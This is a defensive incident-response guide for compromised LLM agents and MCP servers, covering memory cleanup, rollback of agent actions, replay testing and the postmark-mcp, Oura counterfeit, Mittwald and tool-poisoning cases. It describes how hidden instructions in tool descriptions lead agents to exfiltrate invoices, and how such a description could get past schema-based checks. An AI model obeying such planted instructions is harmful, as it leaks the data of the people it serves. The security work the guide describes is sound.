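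Rolling back an agent's memory can restore contaminated state, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. This would happen if the snapshot contained an earlier note from the attacker that staff hadn't found. A memory snapshot also excludes hooks, tool settings and any memory that a vendor holds. Staff should restore the memory, summaries and search index from the same point in time, because a newer summary could reintroduce the attacker's instruction.

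The evidence doesn't show which repair works best. Chen and colleagues drew on 683 papers and found that most of the work is about keeping bad entries out, controlling when they take effect and containing them locally. Evidence on repairing descendants, or on testing an agent after it has started learning again, "remains sparse". The rule above therefore rests on reasoning about how memories spread, so the shop should test its own repair.

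### Undoing what the agent did

Cleaning an agent's memory doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending payments or changing addresses. Staff can sort these actions into reversible, correctable and irreversible ones. An action is reversible if staff can restore exactly what was there before. It is correctable if it has already affected someone but a further action can make up for it. If an action is irreversible, staff can only limit the harm.

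In this invented example, the shop's agent took 600 wrong actions before the analyst stopped it.

| Group | Actions | Where staff find them | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible (250) | 180 address changes on orders that haven't shipped | Change history in the orders database | Restore the old address |
| | 70 refunds that are waiting to be paid | Payment system's queue | Cancel them |
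| Correctable (320) | 120 refunds already paid | Payment company's transaction records | Ask the customers to repay |
| | 25 parcels sent to the wrong address | Courier's records | Recall the parcel or send another |
| | 175 replies with false information about returns | Helpdesk's record of sent messages | Send a correction |
| Irreversible (30) | 30 emails that gave customers' details to an outsider | Mail service's delivery records | Warn the customers and ask the recipient to delete the data |

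The list of actions to undo should come from the systems that carried them out, because the agent's own log may be incomplete or false. Staff then match this list against the agent's log by time, account, recipient and amount. If the systems recorded 600 actions and the agent's log contains only 588 of them, the other 12 need an explanation. Someone may be using a stolen token, or an MCP server may be adding its own actions, and in either case the incident isn't over.

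Actions can become harder to undo as time passes. If the courier collects at 7am on Monday, staff can reverse the 180 address changes until then, but afterwards some parcels will go to the wrong address. Staff should start with the action that has the nearest deadline, even if another is more serious. At £50 each, cancelling the 70 waiting refunds saves up to £3,500, while the 120 already sent could cost £6,000 if no customer repays.

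Restoring old values automatically can cause new errors. For example, a customer who has moved may have already replaced a wrong delivery address with their new one, and a script that restores the pre-incident address would overwrite that correction. The script should change a record only if it still holds the value that the agent wrote, and pass the rest to a person. The agent under investigation shouldn't do this work, since it may still be following the attacker's instruction.

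### Testing the agent before it returns

Staff should replay the attack against a cleaned copy of the agent, using dummy data and tools that record each call without carrying it out. The attack succeeds if the agent attempts the harmful call, even if another safeguard would have blocked it. Staff should also run the test on a copy of the compromised agent to check that the replay works. If the attack succeeds in 45 of 50 trials before the cleaning and in none of 50 afterwards, the cleaning has made a difference, but a drop from one success to none means little.

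Even 50 clean trials leave a fair amount of doubt. If the agent fails with probability *p* each time and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The true failure rate could therefore be about 6%. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

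| Clean trials in a row | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Anyone can send the shop a ticket, so an attacker can keep trying. At a failure rate of 5.8%, the chance that at least one of 20 hostile tickets succeeds is about 70%. At 1%, it is still 18%. The shop can't realistically run enough trials to justify letting the agent send money without a limit, so it still needs a cap in the payment system.

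The table doesn't apply if staff see a failure in 50 trials and then keep running new batches of 50 until one has no failures. An agent that fails 5% of the time passes a batch of 50 in about 8% of cases, and has a 55% chance of passing at least one of ten batches. Staff should choose the number of trials in advance and count every trial since the last change to the agent. They should also reset the memory between trials, because the trials aren't independent if the agent remembers the previous one.

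Fifty copies of the same ticket test only that ticket, so the set should also include reworded versions and two-session trials, in which the agent reads the hostile text in one session and handles an ordinary request in the next. The two-session trials matter for memory because the first session may look normal. If the shop has switched to a fallback model, it needs to rerun the trials with that model.

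The agent can then regain its permissions in stages, read access before write access, with a condition to meet before each step:

| Stage | What the agent may do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read tickets and orders, and draft replies | Staff have checked 299 randomly chosen drafts and found nothing wrong |
| 2 | Reply to the person who opened the ticket | Every scheduled job has run at least once without an alert |
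| 3 | Issue refunds and change addresses with approval | Reviewers have found no request that the ticket doesn't support |
| 4 | Issue refunds without approval, at a lower limit than before | The payment records match the tickets for a month |

Checking 299 drafts at 30 seconds each takes about two and a half hours. The drafts show whether an old instruction is still affecting the agent's work, but the replay is needed to test whether a new one would succeed, because ordinary tickets rarely contain an attack. During the first stage, the agent shouldn't be able to send search queries to outside servers, since a query can carry data out.

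The agent will start writing notes again once it is back in service, so staff should keep the clean snapshot. Every day, they should search new notes, summaries and index entries for the attacker's address and any known wording from the attack. They should also set an alert for any change to instruction files, hooks or tool settings. This monitoring has to last longer than the interval between runs of the least frequent scheduled job, because an instruction hidden in a monthly report won't take effect until the report runs. If a deleted entry comes back, something is still writing it, and staff should return the agent to read-only access while they find the source.

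## When an MCP server you use is compromised

Cleaning an agent achieves little if one of its MCP servers is still supplying malicious text or running malicious code. A customer often can't repair the server, but can decide which agents connect to it and revoke the credentials it holds. The work involved depends on what the attacker changed.

### Four things an attacker can change

| What changed | Example | Does the tool description change? | Where a customer can see it |
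|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a package | A release of postmark-mcp that copied users' emails | No | The package's files, or the mail service's records |
| A tool description | The invoice tool in a scenario from Microsoft | Yes | The tool list that the server sends |
| The whole server, swapped for a counterfeit in a registry | A copy of a server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker | There is no approved version to compare | The publisher's name and the contents of the download |
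| The hosting company's systems | Smithery, October 2025 | Only if the intruder edits it | Usually nowhere, until somebody reports the breach |

A breach at the hosting company is the hardest for a customer to notice. *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches* (Maheshwar, 2025) describes a flaw that researchers at the security company GitGuardian found in Smithery, which hosts MCP servers for other developers. The flaw let them copy files from the machine that built those servers, and one file contained a token that controlled more than 3,000 applications, most of them MCP servers. An attacker with that token could have run commands inside the servers and collected the API keys that customers' agents sent to them, without changing the servers' names or tool descriptions.

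A genuine publisher can also ship malicious code. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, lists as malicious versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of the MCP server package from Postman, a developer tools company unrelated to Postmark.

### The fake Postmark server

On 15 September 2025, a developer uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm. The code was a copy of the MCP server that the email service Postmark maintains on GitHub. Postmark had never published its server on npm, so the name was free. Two days later, according to The Hacker News (2025), the developer released version 1.0.16 with one new line of code, which put the developer's address in the blind-copy field of every email. Many users had set the package to always run the latest version, and as *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out, they began leaking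 email without knowing it.

The security company Koi found the change because its scanning software flagged new behaviour in version 1.0.16. Koi published its findings on 25 September, about eight days after the release. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm, which had no effect on copies already installed.

The tool was clean for about two days before it turned malicious, although Koi warns that a tool like this can be legitimate for months. A late-September record in ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* lists version 1.0.9 as 14 days old, and ReversingLabs lists version 1.0.18, a later malicious release, as 12 days old. A responder therefore had to search about a week of email rather than several months.

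Nobody knows how many organisations lost email, and neither Koi nor Postmark names any. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were losing a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Download counts are a poor basis for such a guess. Tenable's *Download pumping*, published in May 2026, found that automated systems such as mirrors and security scanners download each new npm version 100 to 150 times. At that rate, the package's roughly 18 versions would have drawn 1,800 to 2,700 automated downloads, more than its actual total of 1,643. Automated traffic may have been lighter in 2025, but the real number of victims could still be far below 300.

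### The counterfeit Oura Ring server

The attackers behind the counterfeit Oura server prepared for much longer. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the attack to SmartLoader, a malware operation that previously targeted people looking for pirated software. The attackers copied a genuine open-source server that lets an AI assistant read a user's sleep and health data. About three months before Straiker's report of 5 February, they set up at least five GitHub accounts with copies of the project to make it seem to have a community. About a month later, a new account published a version containing malware. This version listed the fake accounts as contributors and left out the original author. The attackers then submitted it to MCP Market, a directory where developers look for servers.

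The source code on GitHub matched the original, but the downloadable archive contained an extra file, `resource.txt`, with a disguised script. When run on a Windows computer, the script installed itself in the user's profile and created scheduled tasks that looked like Realtek audio software. It then fetched StealC, an infostealer that took browser passwords, session cookies, cloud tokens, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Stafford (2026), in *Someone Cloned an Oura Ring MCP Server and Poisoned the Supply Chain*, notes that checking a hash of the source code would have missed this, because the malware was only in the archive.

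Straiker's researchers identified SmartLoader by running the malware and reading its commands from memory, though they don't explain what first led them to the project. The malicious version had been online for about two months by then, and The Hacker News (2026) reported later in February that MCP Market still listed it. Straiker says thousands of developers were exposed but doesn't say how many downloads or infections there were. It also doesn't give a version number, so responders have to search for the extra file and the scheduled tasks.

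A familiar name is weak evidence that a server is genuine. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differ only in a prefix or suffix, such as `-mcp` and `-mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Some counterfeits run their code during installation, before an agent uses them. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a fake version of the official Postgres MCP server that sends out the computer's name in this way.

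### The invoice tool that changed after approval

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool description. In June 2026, Microsoft described how this could happen to a finance team that uses an agent to handle suppliers' invoices. Microsoft presents the scenario as an attack pattern and names no victim, but it says attackers were using the techniques against company agents in 2026.

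1. The team connects its agent to a list of approved suppliers, to its email and to another company's MCP server that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves that server, but nobody does a separate security review.
2. A developer updates the server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description that the model reads now contains a hidden block of instructions. It tells the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to its request, supposedly for a fraud check.
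3. The new description takes effect at once, because the team's settings don't require approval for such a change.
4. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the thirty invoices and sends them along with the bank details.
5. The server replies that the details are valid and passes the invoices to the attacker. The analyst sees a normal answer.

The agent reads the invoices with the analyst's permissions and sends them to a server the team has approved, so neither an access check nor an alert for new destinations would stop the transfer. Counting the records in each request might, because a request that normally concerns one supplier now contains thirty invoices. Microsoft recommends software that inspects the contents of tool calls and can block sensitive data. It gives much less advice on what to do after the invoices have been sent.

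### Where a hash comparison helps

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) proposes storing a hash of each tool's description and input schema (the list of arguments the tool accepts) when the server first presents them. The host or a gateway then recomputes the hash whenever the server sends its tool list. If the hash has changed, it should withhold the tool from the model until someone has read the new text. In Microsoft's scenario, this would stop the attack at step 3, before the analyst had asked anything. An alert alone could come too late, because the model reads the new description as soon as the host adds it to a prompt.

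Scanning the text for suspicious wording is a weaker check. The same study's scanner rejected 20 of 45 test attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they mentioned another tool from the same server.

The hash should cover the description as well as the schema. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proposes asking for approval only when a new schema would let the agent do something it couldn't do before. In one of its examples, Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a computer, added an argument for choosing the program that interprets each command. The paper surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asks for approval again after such a change, though it couldn't determine whether two of them do. The proposed rule would catch the change to Desktop Commander, but it ignores a new description if the schema stays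 the same. The attacker in Microsoft's scenario could get round the rule with a new description that tells the agent to put the invoice summary in an existing text field.

Comparing hashes of tool descriptions would not have caught postmark-mcp, because the hidden recipient was in the code and the email tool could keep the same description and arguments. Ameur and colleagues found the same limit in their staged tests, where none of the rules they tried detected a change in behaviour when the schema stayed identical.

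If a package runs on the customer's own computers, staff can also hash its files. The hash changes with every release, whether or not the new code is malicious, so staff can use it to notice when there is new code to inspect. Comparing version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp with 1.0.16 would have shown one new line. Customers can't inspect the files of a server that another company hosts, so they have to judge it by its behaviour.

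*ProbeID* (2026) tests a way to do that, by sending a tool predetermined requests and comparing its replies with those recorded at approval. In an experiment where tools turned hostile after approval, this cut corrupted calls from 93 to 20, although it also refused some calls. But the fake Postmark server sent its users normal confirmations, so comparing replies would probably have missed it. To detect it, staff would have had to send a test email and look up its recipients in Postmark's records.

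A changed hash usually doesn't mean that a server has been compromised. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, studied all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. A scan of the source code of 14,353 servers found no openly poisoned tool descriptions, though it couldn't detect disguised ones. Kraishan also found 370 servers whose registry entry had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these were probably ordinary migrations, but installed clients aren't notified of a move, so staff should record the server's address along with the hashes.

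### The response, in order

Suppose two people on the furniture shop's marketing team installed postmark-mcp on their laptops to send newsletters and didn't tell anyone. On 25 September, the shop's security analyst reads Koi's report.

The analyst should block the server everywhere before working out who uses it, by disabling it in the gateway, blocking the package in any internal copy of npm, and using each computer's security software to stop it from running. The gateway alone isn't enough, because a local MCP server exchanges messages with the host on the same computer. Blocking the attacker's domain on the shop's network wouldn't help, because the laptops never contact it. The package sends email through Postmark, whose servers deliver the extra copy. Cancelling the shop's Postmark key stops the copying on every laptop at once, including any not yet found. It would also stop order confirmations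 if they use the same key, which is another reason to give each workflow its own.

The analyst next has to find every installation. The server inventory lists only what staff registered, so the analyst also has to search the settings of AI applications, package folders and caches, build machines and downloaded archives. The counterfeit Oura server came as a ZIP file, which leaves no entry in a package manager. Other malware may also have added a server without anyone choosing it. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) describes malicious npm packages that registered their own MCP server in coding assistants such as Cursor. For postmark-mcp, the analyst can check the results against mail records, because any email with the attacker's address as a hidden recipient must have come from an installation. If the records show three sending accounts and the analyst has found only two laptops, the analyst has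 to keep searching.

Staff should then preserve the package and its tool descriptions before anyone removes them. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm, so the copies on the laptops may be the only ones the shop can get. The analyst should save the installed files, the original archive, the application's settings and the lock file, which records the exact version of each package. If the server is hosted elsewhere, the shop can get the earlier description only from its own logs, because the public registry doesn't store tool definitions. Staff can safely restart the server to see its description only on an isolated computer with no real credentials.

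After that, or sooner if copying the evidence takes a while, staff revoke the credentials at the services that issued them. What to revoke depends on the incident:

| Incident | Credentials the server held | Other credentials at risk |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | The Postmark key | Passwords, keys and reset links in emails sent since 17 September |
| Counterfeit Oura server | The token for the user's health data | Everything saved in the browser, cloud sessions, login keys, wallets |
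| Altered invoice tool | Any account or key for the bank details service | Secrets in the text that the agent attached |
| Breached hosting company | All keys and tokens that customers stored there or agents sent | Accounts that those keys can open |

Koi and Postmark both advise users to replace any credentials they sent by email, but neither mentions the Postmark key. The published backdoor only copied emails, and nothing suggests that it stole keys. Replacing the key is still sensible, because the package had access to it in order to send email. In the invoice scenario, the agent read the supplier list and the mailbox, so the hostile server never received the credentials for them.

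Staff need to correct a changed MCP server address before they enter a new token, as with a changed model address. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* describes a demonstration in which a malicious package changed the MCP server addresses in Claude Code's settings to route traffic through the attacker's server. The sessions could still look legitimate.

Any machine where the server ran malicious code needs rebuilding from a clean image, unless staff know exactly what the code did. The counterfeit Oura server therefore requires wiping the computer. For postmark-mcp, removing only the package is defensible if an analyst has compared the installed version with the genuine code and found only the extra line. Version 1.0.18 needs particular care because ReversingLabs classed its behaviour as that of an infostealer, though this may refer only to the copied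 emails. If the server ran in a container with no access to the rest of the computer, replacing the container may be enough. *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* (Barr, 2025) reports that containers, especially with network restrictions, were an effective defence for MCP servers during a wider attack on npm that month. Barr works for Stacklok, which sells software for running MCP servers in containers.

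A hosted server doesn't normally run code on its customers' computers, so those computers usually don't need rebuilding. But Maheshwar lists a flaw in mcp-remote, a popular program for connecting to hosted servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the customer's machine. A poisoned description could also persuade a coding agent to run a command. Staff should check the version of the connecting software and the agent's tool calls before ruling out a rebuild.

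The last step is to review everything the server could reach, including the data it received, the accounts its credentials could open, and anything its replies made the agent do with other tools. The agent's memory also needs review, since it may contain an instruction from the server. In Microsoft's scenario, the "last thirty" invoices change as new ones arrive. If the finance team receives ten a day, none are paid in the meantime and the agent makes one such call each day for 14 days, the attacker gets 160 different invoices (30 on the first day and 10 on each of the next 13). Staff who checked only one call would conclude that only thirty had leaked, so they need the arguments of every call since the description changed.

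### Why uninstalling is not enough

Uninstalling a package deletes its files from one computer but doesn't revoke a bearer token that an attacker has copied. Deleting the token from the application's settings doesn't revoke it either.

Uninstalling an MCP server does not remove malware that has already spread outside the package's folder. In the Oura case, the scheduled tasks could keep running the malware from two other folders after a user deleted the MCP server, and the malware could then steal replacement passwords as the user typed them. Staff should therefore cancel the old credentials immediately from a clean computer, and enter new ones on the affected machine only after rebuilding it.

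### Conditions for reconnecting

A counterfeit server should never be put back into use. The shop's marketing team can switch to the server Postmark maintains, which would have been enough to avoid this theft, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). A genuine server that was compromised should return to use only after its publisher or host has explained how the attacker got in, which versions and dates were affected, and how it closed the route. A hosting company should also confirm that it has replaced its own keys, because otherwise the intruder may be able to read customers' new tokens as they arrive.

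The customer should then pin the package, so that every computer runs one exact version with a known hash and nothing updates automatically. Tenable also recommends waiting three or four days before installing a new version, because researchers usually find malicious releases within a couple of days. That would have been too short for postmark-mcp, which Koi exposed after eight days. A two-week wait would have been long enough, but it would also delay security fixes, so staff need a way to approve urgent fixes early. Waiting wouldn't have helped with the Oura counterfeit, which was still available after two months.

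Somebody has to read every tool description in full, as the model will receive it, and store the approved text with its hash. Microsoft advises treating a change to a description like a change to the agent's own instructions. For a hosted server, the customer can pin the descriptions but not the code behind them, so limits on what the server can do matter more.

When the server is restored, it should have fewer permissions than before. Microsoft recommends turning off the setting that allows all of a server's tools and enabling only those the agent needs. The marketing team's server could have a Postmark key that no other workflow uses and run in a container that can't read the rest of the laptop. A network rule could let it connect only to Postmark, although that wouldn't have stopped the blind copies.

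A person has to approve later changes, which takes time. Ameur and colleagues counted the approvals that different rules would require across 565 updates to 39 MCP servers. Requiring approval for every change to an existing tool's description or schema would have produced 2,004 requests, compared with 645 under their narrower rule. The official reference servers averaged about one request for every three updates, while servers from other publishers averaged more than eight per update. Many of those requests come in batches. For example, one server added the same two arguments to 37 tools, and a reviewer could approve all 37 changes together.

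The shop could apply the stricter rule to all its MCP servers because it had only three. A company with hundreds might apply it only to servers that can send data out or change records, and use the narrower rule for the rest. A poisoned description on a server under the narrower rule could still steer the agent towards its other tools, so the company would have to keep those servers away from agents that handle money or customers' data.

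## When an MCP server you run is compromised

An organisation that runs an MCP server for customers is also responsible for the credentials that authorise the server to act for them. In autumn 2026 an attacker stole such credentials from Mittwald, a German web host used mainly by web agencies. Mittwald's MCP server let customers' AI assistants manage websites through mStudio, the company's control panel.

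### The Mittwald breach, day by day

Mittwald published an incident report and a list of answers for customers, both in German. Cornelißen (*Mittwald*, 2026) and David (*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, 2026) give the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Mittwald |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October | Tests the flaw in the MCP server for the first time | Notices nothing |
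| From 23 October | Behaves like an ordinary customer, opens test accounts and tries simple injection attacks | Notices nothing |
| 27 October | Opens another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later | Notices nothing |
| 4 November | | Spots unusual behaviour, locks the attacker's first account, identifies the MCP server as the way in and switches it off |
| 5 November | | Blocks projects with traces of the attacker, closes mStudio logins and SSH (remote command-line access), calls in outside investigators and informs the authorities |
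| 6 November | | Finishes examining the server and 56 compromised projects; repeated scans find no others |
| 7 November | | Reopens mStudio and SSH |
| Night of 11–12 November | Attacks again, through a flaw in the company website | Takes the website offline and closes mStudio, the customer centre and SSH |
| 13 November | | Restores all of them, but not the MCP server |

The attacker took session tokens, which prove to a service that somebody has already logged in. Each token gave the attacker its owner's rights in mStudio, including access to every project the owner could reach. Switching off the MCP server on 4 November stopped further thefts through it, but a stolen token could still open mStudio directly, and Mittwald didn't close the mStudio login until the next day. *Mittwald gehackt*, written on 6 November by the Swiss hosting company Cyberdine Systems, reports that the tokens no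 longer worked. None of these accounts gives the time Mittwald revoked them, so it is unknown how long they still worked after the server shut down.

Customers' websites stayed online, except those in projects Mittwald had blocked. The company could take the drastic step of closing the control panel for two days because doing so didn't shut down everything customers managed through it.

The second attack used a different entry point, so repairing the MCP server couldn't have prevented it. Mittwald said the attackers neither took over nor defaced the website, and that it had found no evidence of access to internal systems. A company that has just announced a breach should expect people to try to break into its other public systems, and should check those systems before it ends the investigation.

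Mittwald promised a detailed account for the week of 9 November, but it had not appeared by 13 November, and a news search found no later report or correction. Mittwald has therefore not said publicly what the flaw was. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it is unclear whether the fault was in the company's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries.

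Mittwald believes the attacker used AI. Its managing director, Robert Meyer, points to the logs, where in some cases only seconds passed between steps that would take a person much longer. This speed is good evidence of automation, but an ordinary script is fast too. According to Martin, Mittwald offered no other evidence and did not immediately respond when asked to distinguish AI tools from scripts. The containment steps are the same either way. When an intruder needs only seconds per step, staff should cancel tokens in bulk and identify the unaffected ones later.

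### Close the server, then cancel the tokens

Suppose the furniture shop runs an MCP server for 400 interior designers, whose AI assistants use it to check stock, place orders on account and change delivery addresses. The shop's analyst finds that somebody has been reading the login tokens the server holds.

The analyst should first block all traffic to the server at its gateway, including traffic to any test copy or old address that still works. The server program can keep running until staff have copied its memory, which may show which tokens the attacker read. Staff must block traffic before they cancel the tokens, because many AI applications automatically request a new token when the old one fails. If the compromised server is still reachable, the attacker can read the new tokens too.

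Staff then cancel the tokens in every system that accepts them, which usually means more than one operation.

| Credential | How to cancel it | What may still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Login session on the shop's trade website | Delete the session from the website's records | Keys and users that someone added during the session |
| Signed access token | Block it in each system that accepts it, or replace the key that signs all tokens | The token itself, in any system that checks only the signature and expiry date against the old key |
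| Refresh token, which obtains new access tokens | Revoke it at the identity provider | Access tokens that the provider has already issued |
| API key | Delete it in the system that issued it | Other keys on the same account |
| The server's own database and cloud credentials | Replace them | Connections that are already open |

Some MCP servers put a business system's token inside the token they issue to the AI application. Cancelling the outer token then leaves the inner one working for anyone who has extracted it. Staff can check that cancellation worked by trying a cancelled token from a test account against each system and confirming that it fails in all of them.

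Replacing the signing key cancels every signed token once all systems have stopped trusting the old key, and all 400 designers then have to log in again. That is little trouble compared with working out which tokens the attacker copied. Mittwald also revoked all tokens, and blocked API keys as a precaution.

The last row of the table matters most if the flaw lets an outsider use the server's own access. One such flaw is server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. These can include internal systems that trust the server, or a cloud service that gives it credentials. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a researcher's account of this flaw in the MCP servers of Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city.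 After such an attack, staff have to read the log of the server's outgoing requests as well as the incoming ones.

### Why an added SSH key survives

A web host's customers often use SSH to log in to the computer that runs their website. The customer keeps a private key, and the host stores the matching public key in a list. When someone connects, the computer checks whether they hold a private key that matches an entry in the list, regardless of whether anyone is logged in to the control panel.

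A thief with a stolen session token might open the control panel and add their own public key. If staff then revoke the session, the thief loses the control panel but can still connect by SSH. Changing the customer's password or turning on a second login step doesn't remove that access, so someone has to delete the key from the list of authorized keys.

Mittwald told customers to look for added SSH keys, and especially for SSH users they hadn't created, though there is no published report that the attacker added any keys. The company closed SSH to everyone on 5 November, so nobody could use such a key during the investigation. Any key the investigators missed would have worked again on 7 November.

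The operator can search for these additions far more efficiently than its customers can. One database query can list every user, SSH key, API key, mail forwarding rule, scheduled job and connected application created during the incident, along with the token used to create it. Customers then only need to identify their own entries. Staff should also scan the files, because an intruder who can write to a website's folders may plant a key or a malicious page without leaving an entry in the control panel.

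The search should begin with the first known probe. Mittwald treats all data from 27 October as compromised because it says the attacker exploited the flaw that day. However, the attacker had tested the flaw on 21 October and had been opening accounts since the 23rd. The test may have succeeded, and searching another six days of records takes little extra work.

### Tracing activity by token

A stolen token makes the thief's requests look like the customer's. To separate them, investigators need a log that records a hash of the token (never the token itself) with each request, along with the time, the source address and the action.

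In a hypothetical case, one designer's token appears in 310 requests over eight days. The MCP server sent 290 of them to the trade website for her assistant. The other 20 went directly to the website from an address at a hosting company she has never used, all within 40 seconds. Staff can attribute those 20 to the thief, list what they opened or changed, and search for the same address in the other designers' records.

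The same comparison can also detect stolen tokens. If the shop issues tokens only for its MCP server to use, any token sent from elsewhere is probably stolen, and the website can refuse it. Staff could also place a canary token among the real ones. According to David, Mittwald's attacker disguised the preparations as normal customer behaviour, which makes the early probing hard to spot. Using a customer's token from the wrong place is harder to disguise, but the comparison won't catch an attacker who sends every request through the MCP server.

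Responders have to revoke a token even if the log shows no suspicious requests made with it, because the attacker may have copied it for later use and the log may be missing requests.

### Telling customers what they need to do

Mittwald gave customers different advice according to their exposure.

| Group | What Mittwald did or advised |
|---|---|
| Customers whose projects showed traces of the attacker | Blocked the projects and told the customers individually whether anyone had retrieved files, databases or mailboxes |
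| Customers who had used the MCP server after 27 October | Emailed them and told them to assume a compromise |
| Customers who had never set up the MCP server | Told them they had nothing to fix, but recommended two-factor login |

The middle group had four things to do:

1. Change the mStudio password and turn on two-factor login.
2. Check the API keys, project tokens and SSH keys in every project, and delete any they didn't recognise.
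3. Replace the credentials stored in those projects, such as those for databases, email accounts and outside services.
4. Tell everyone else who used the projects.

The order of the second and third steps matters. A customer who changes a database password while the attacker's SSH key still works may give the attacker the new password too. The third step also takes the most work, particularly for an agency with dozens of clients, and only the customer can do most of it. An operator can help by listing the projects each stolen token could access. Mittwald supplied template messages for agencies to send to their clients.

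Mittwald says the attacker read no passwords, and Cyberdine Systems points out that two-factor login doesn't stop someone from using a stolen token, because the login has already happened. Changing passwords and turning on two-factor login protect against a different attack. An operator should tell customers this, because they may otherwise turn on two-factor login and assume they have dealt with the breach.

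The operator should write to the middle group before the investigation is complete, whatever the legal deadline. Once staff know that the server exposed its tokens, they know who used it and what those people should change. They can send a second message when they know which projects the attacker opened.

Customers also need another way to work. Mittwald referred them to its command-line tool instead of the MCP server. A substitute helps only if it doesn't depend on something the operator has also shut down, and on 5 November Mittwald had closed logins, SSH and its APIs. The shop could take designers' orders by phone for a few days. Before changing a delivery address, staff should call the designer back on the number already on file, because the thief may know enough about an account to impersonate its owner.

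### When there is no attacker

In June 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, found a flaw in its MCP server that could show one customer's data to another. Asana had to take the server offline, as Mittwald did, but the rest of the response was different because nobody had broken in. There was no attacker's SSH key to find, and any exposed data would have gone to ordinary customers, who may not have noticed.

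To trace data that the server sent to the wrong account, the operator has to find out who received each answer. The log has to record the account that made the request, the account whose data was in the answer and the connection that carried it. If it records only the request, every entry looks correct. The operator then has to tell the data's owner what leaked and ask the recipient to check whether an agent saved the data in its memory or put it in a summary.

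A similar leak can come from a library the operator didn't write. Many MCP servers use an official software development kit (SDK) to handle the protocol. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes a fault in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the TypeScript SDK that could send one client's data to another. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *MCP-SDK* that the newer 2.x line had the same kind of fault until October.

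The fault arises because MCP matches answers to requests by number, and each client numbers its requests from 0. Two designers' assistants may therefore both be waiting for an answer to request 4. If the server's code creates one connection object at startup and shares it among all clients, the SDK can't reliably tell the two requests apart, and one designer may receive the other's order history. The official examples for four popular web frameworks did this, so developers who followed them probably copied the flaw.

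### When updating the SDK is not enough

On 20 October 2026, the TypeScript SDK's maintainers published five security advisories. In the table, `sdk` is the 1.x package, while `server` and `client` are the 2.x packages.

| Fault | Fixed version | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One client can receive another's answer | `server` 2.3.0 | Change the code so that each request or session has its own server and connection objects |
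| The server accepts tokens meant for another service | `sdk` 1.32.0, `server` 2.3.0 | Turn on the new check and pass it the token's intended recipient |
| One request can exhaust the server's memory | `sdk` 1.32.0, `server` 2.3.0 | Set a limit on the number of input elements and reduce the maximum request size |
| A client can forward keys and request contents to another domain | `sdk` 1.32.0, `client` 2.3.0 | Replace any keys that may have leaked |
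| Experimental background tasks aren't tied to a session | `sdk` 1.32.0 | Nothing |

The first three need changes to the operator's code or settings, and they fail in different ways after an update. The new version blocks sharing of a connection object, so a server with the first fault stops working until someone rewrites that part. This is safe, but a team under pressure might go back to the old version to restore service, which would also restore the leak. Rewriting the code closes the leak even on the old version.

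The token check and the input limit are off by default, so a server with either fault runs normally after the update but is still vulnerable. A scanner that only compares version numbers will report it as fixed. Staff need to send a test copy of the server a valid token issued for another service and an oversized request, and confirm that it rejects both. The token check needs two changes at once. If staff make only the first, the server rejects every request, and someone may be tempted to turn the check off again.

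The token fault also affects revocation. If one identity provider issues tokens for both the shop's staff portal and its MCP server, a token stolen from the portal could also work on the MCP server. An analyst responding to the portal theft might not think to check the MCP server. Until the update is installed, the operator can add a rule rejecting any token not addressed to the MCP server.

The update stops the fourth fault from leaking more credentials, but any that have already leaked remain exposed. When another server redirected an affected client to a different domain, the client could send that domain API keys and, with some kinds of redirect, the secrets used to obtain new tokens. Cornelißen advises replacing those keys if the operator can't rule out such a redirect.

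All five faults involve connections over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use, so servers that only exchange messages with a program on the same computer aren't affected. The advisories came out a day before the first test of Mittwald's server, but no published evidence connects them with that breach.

### What the July 2026 specification changes

Under earlier versions of MCP, a client and server could begin with an introductory exchange, after which the server kept a record of the client and gave it a session ID to attach to later requests. The ID helped investigators group related requests, but it could also be a security weakness. OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) describes how the Python SDK, before version 1.27.2, accepted requests for an existing session without checking that they came from the user who had created it.

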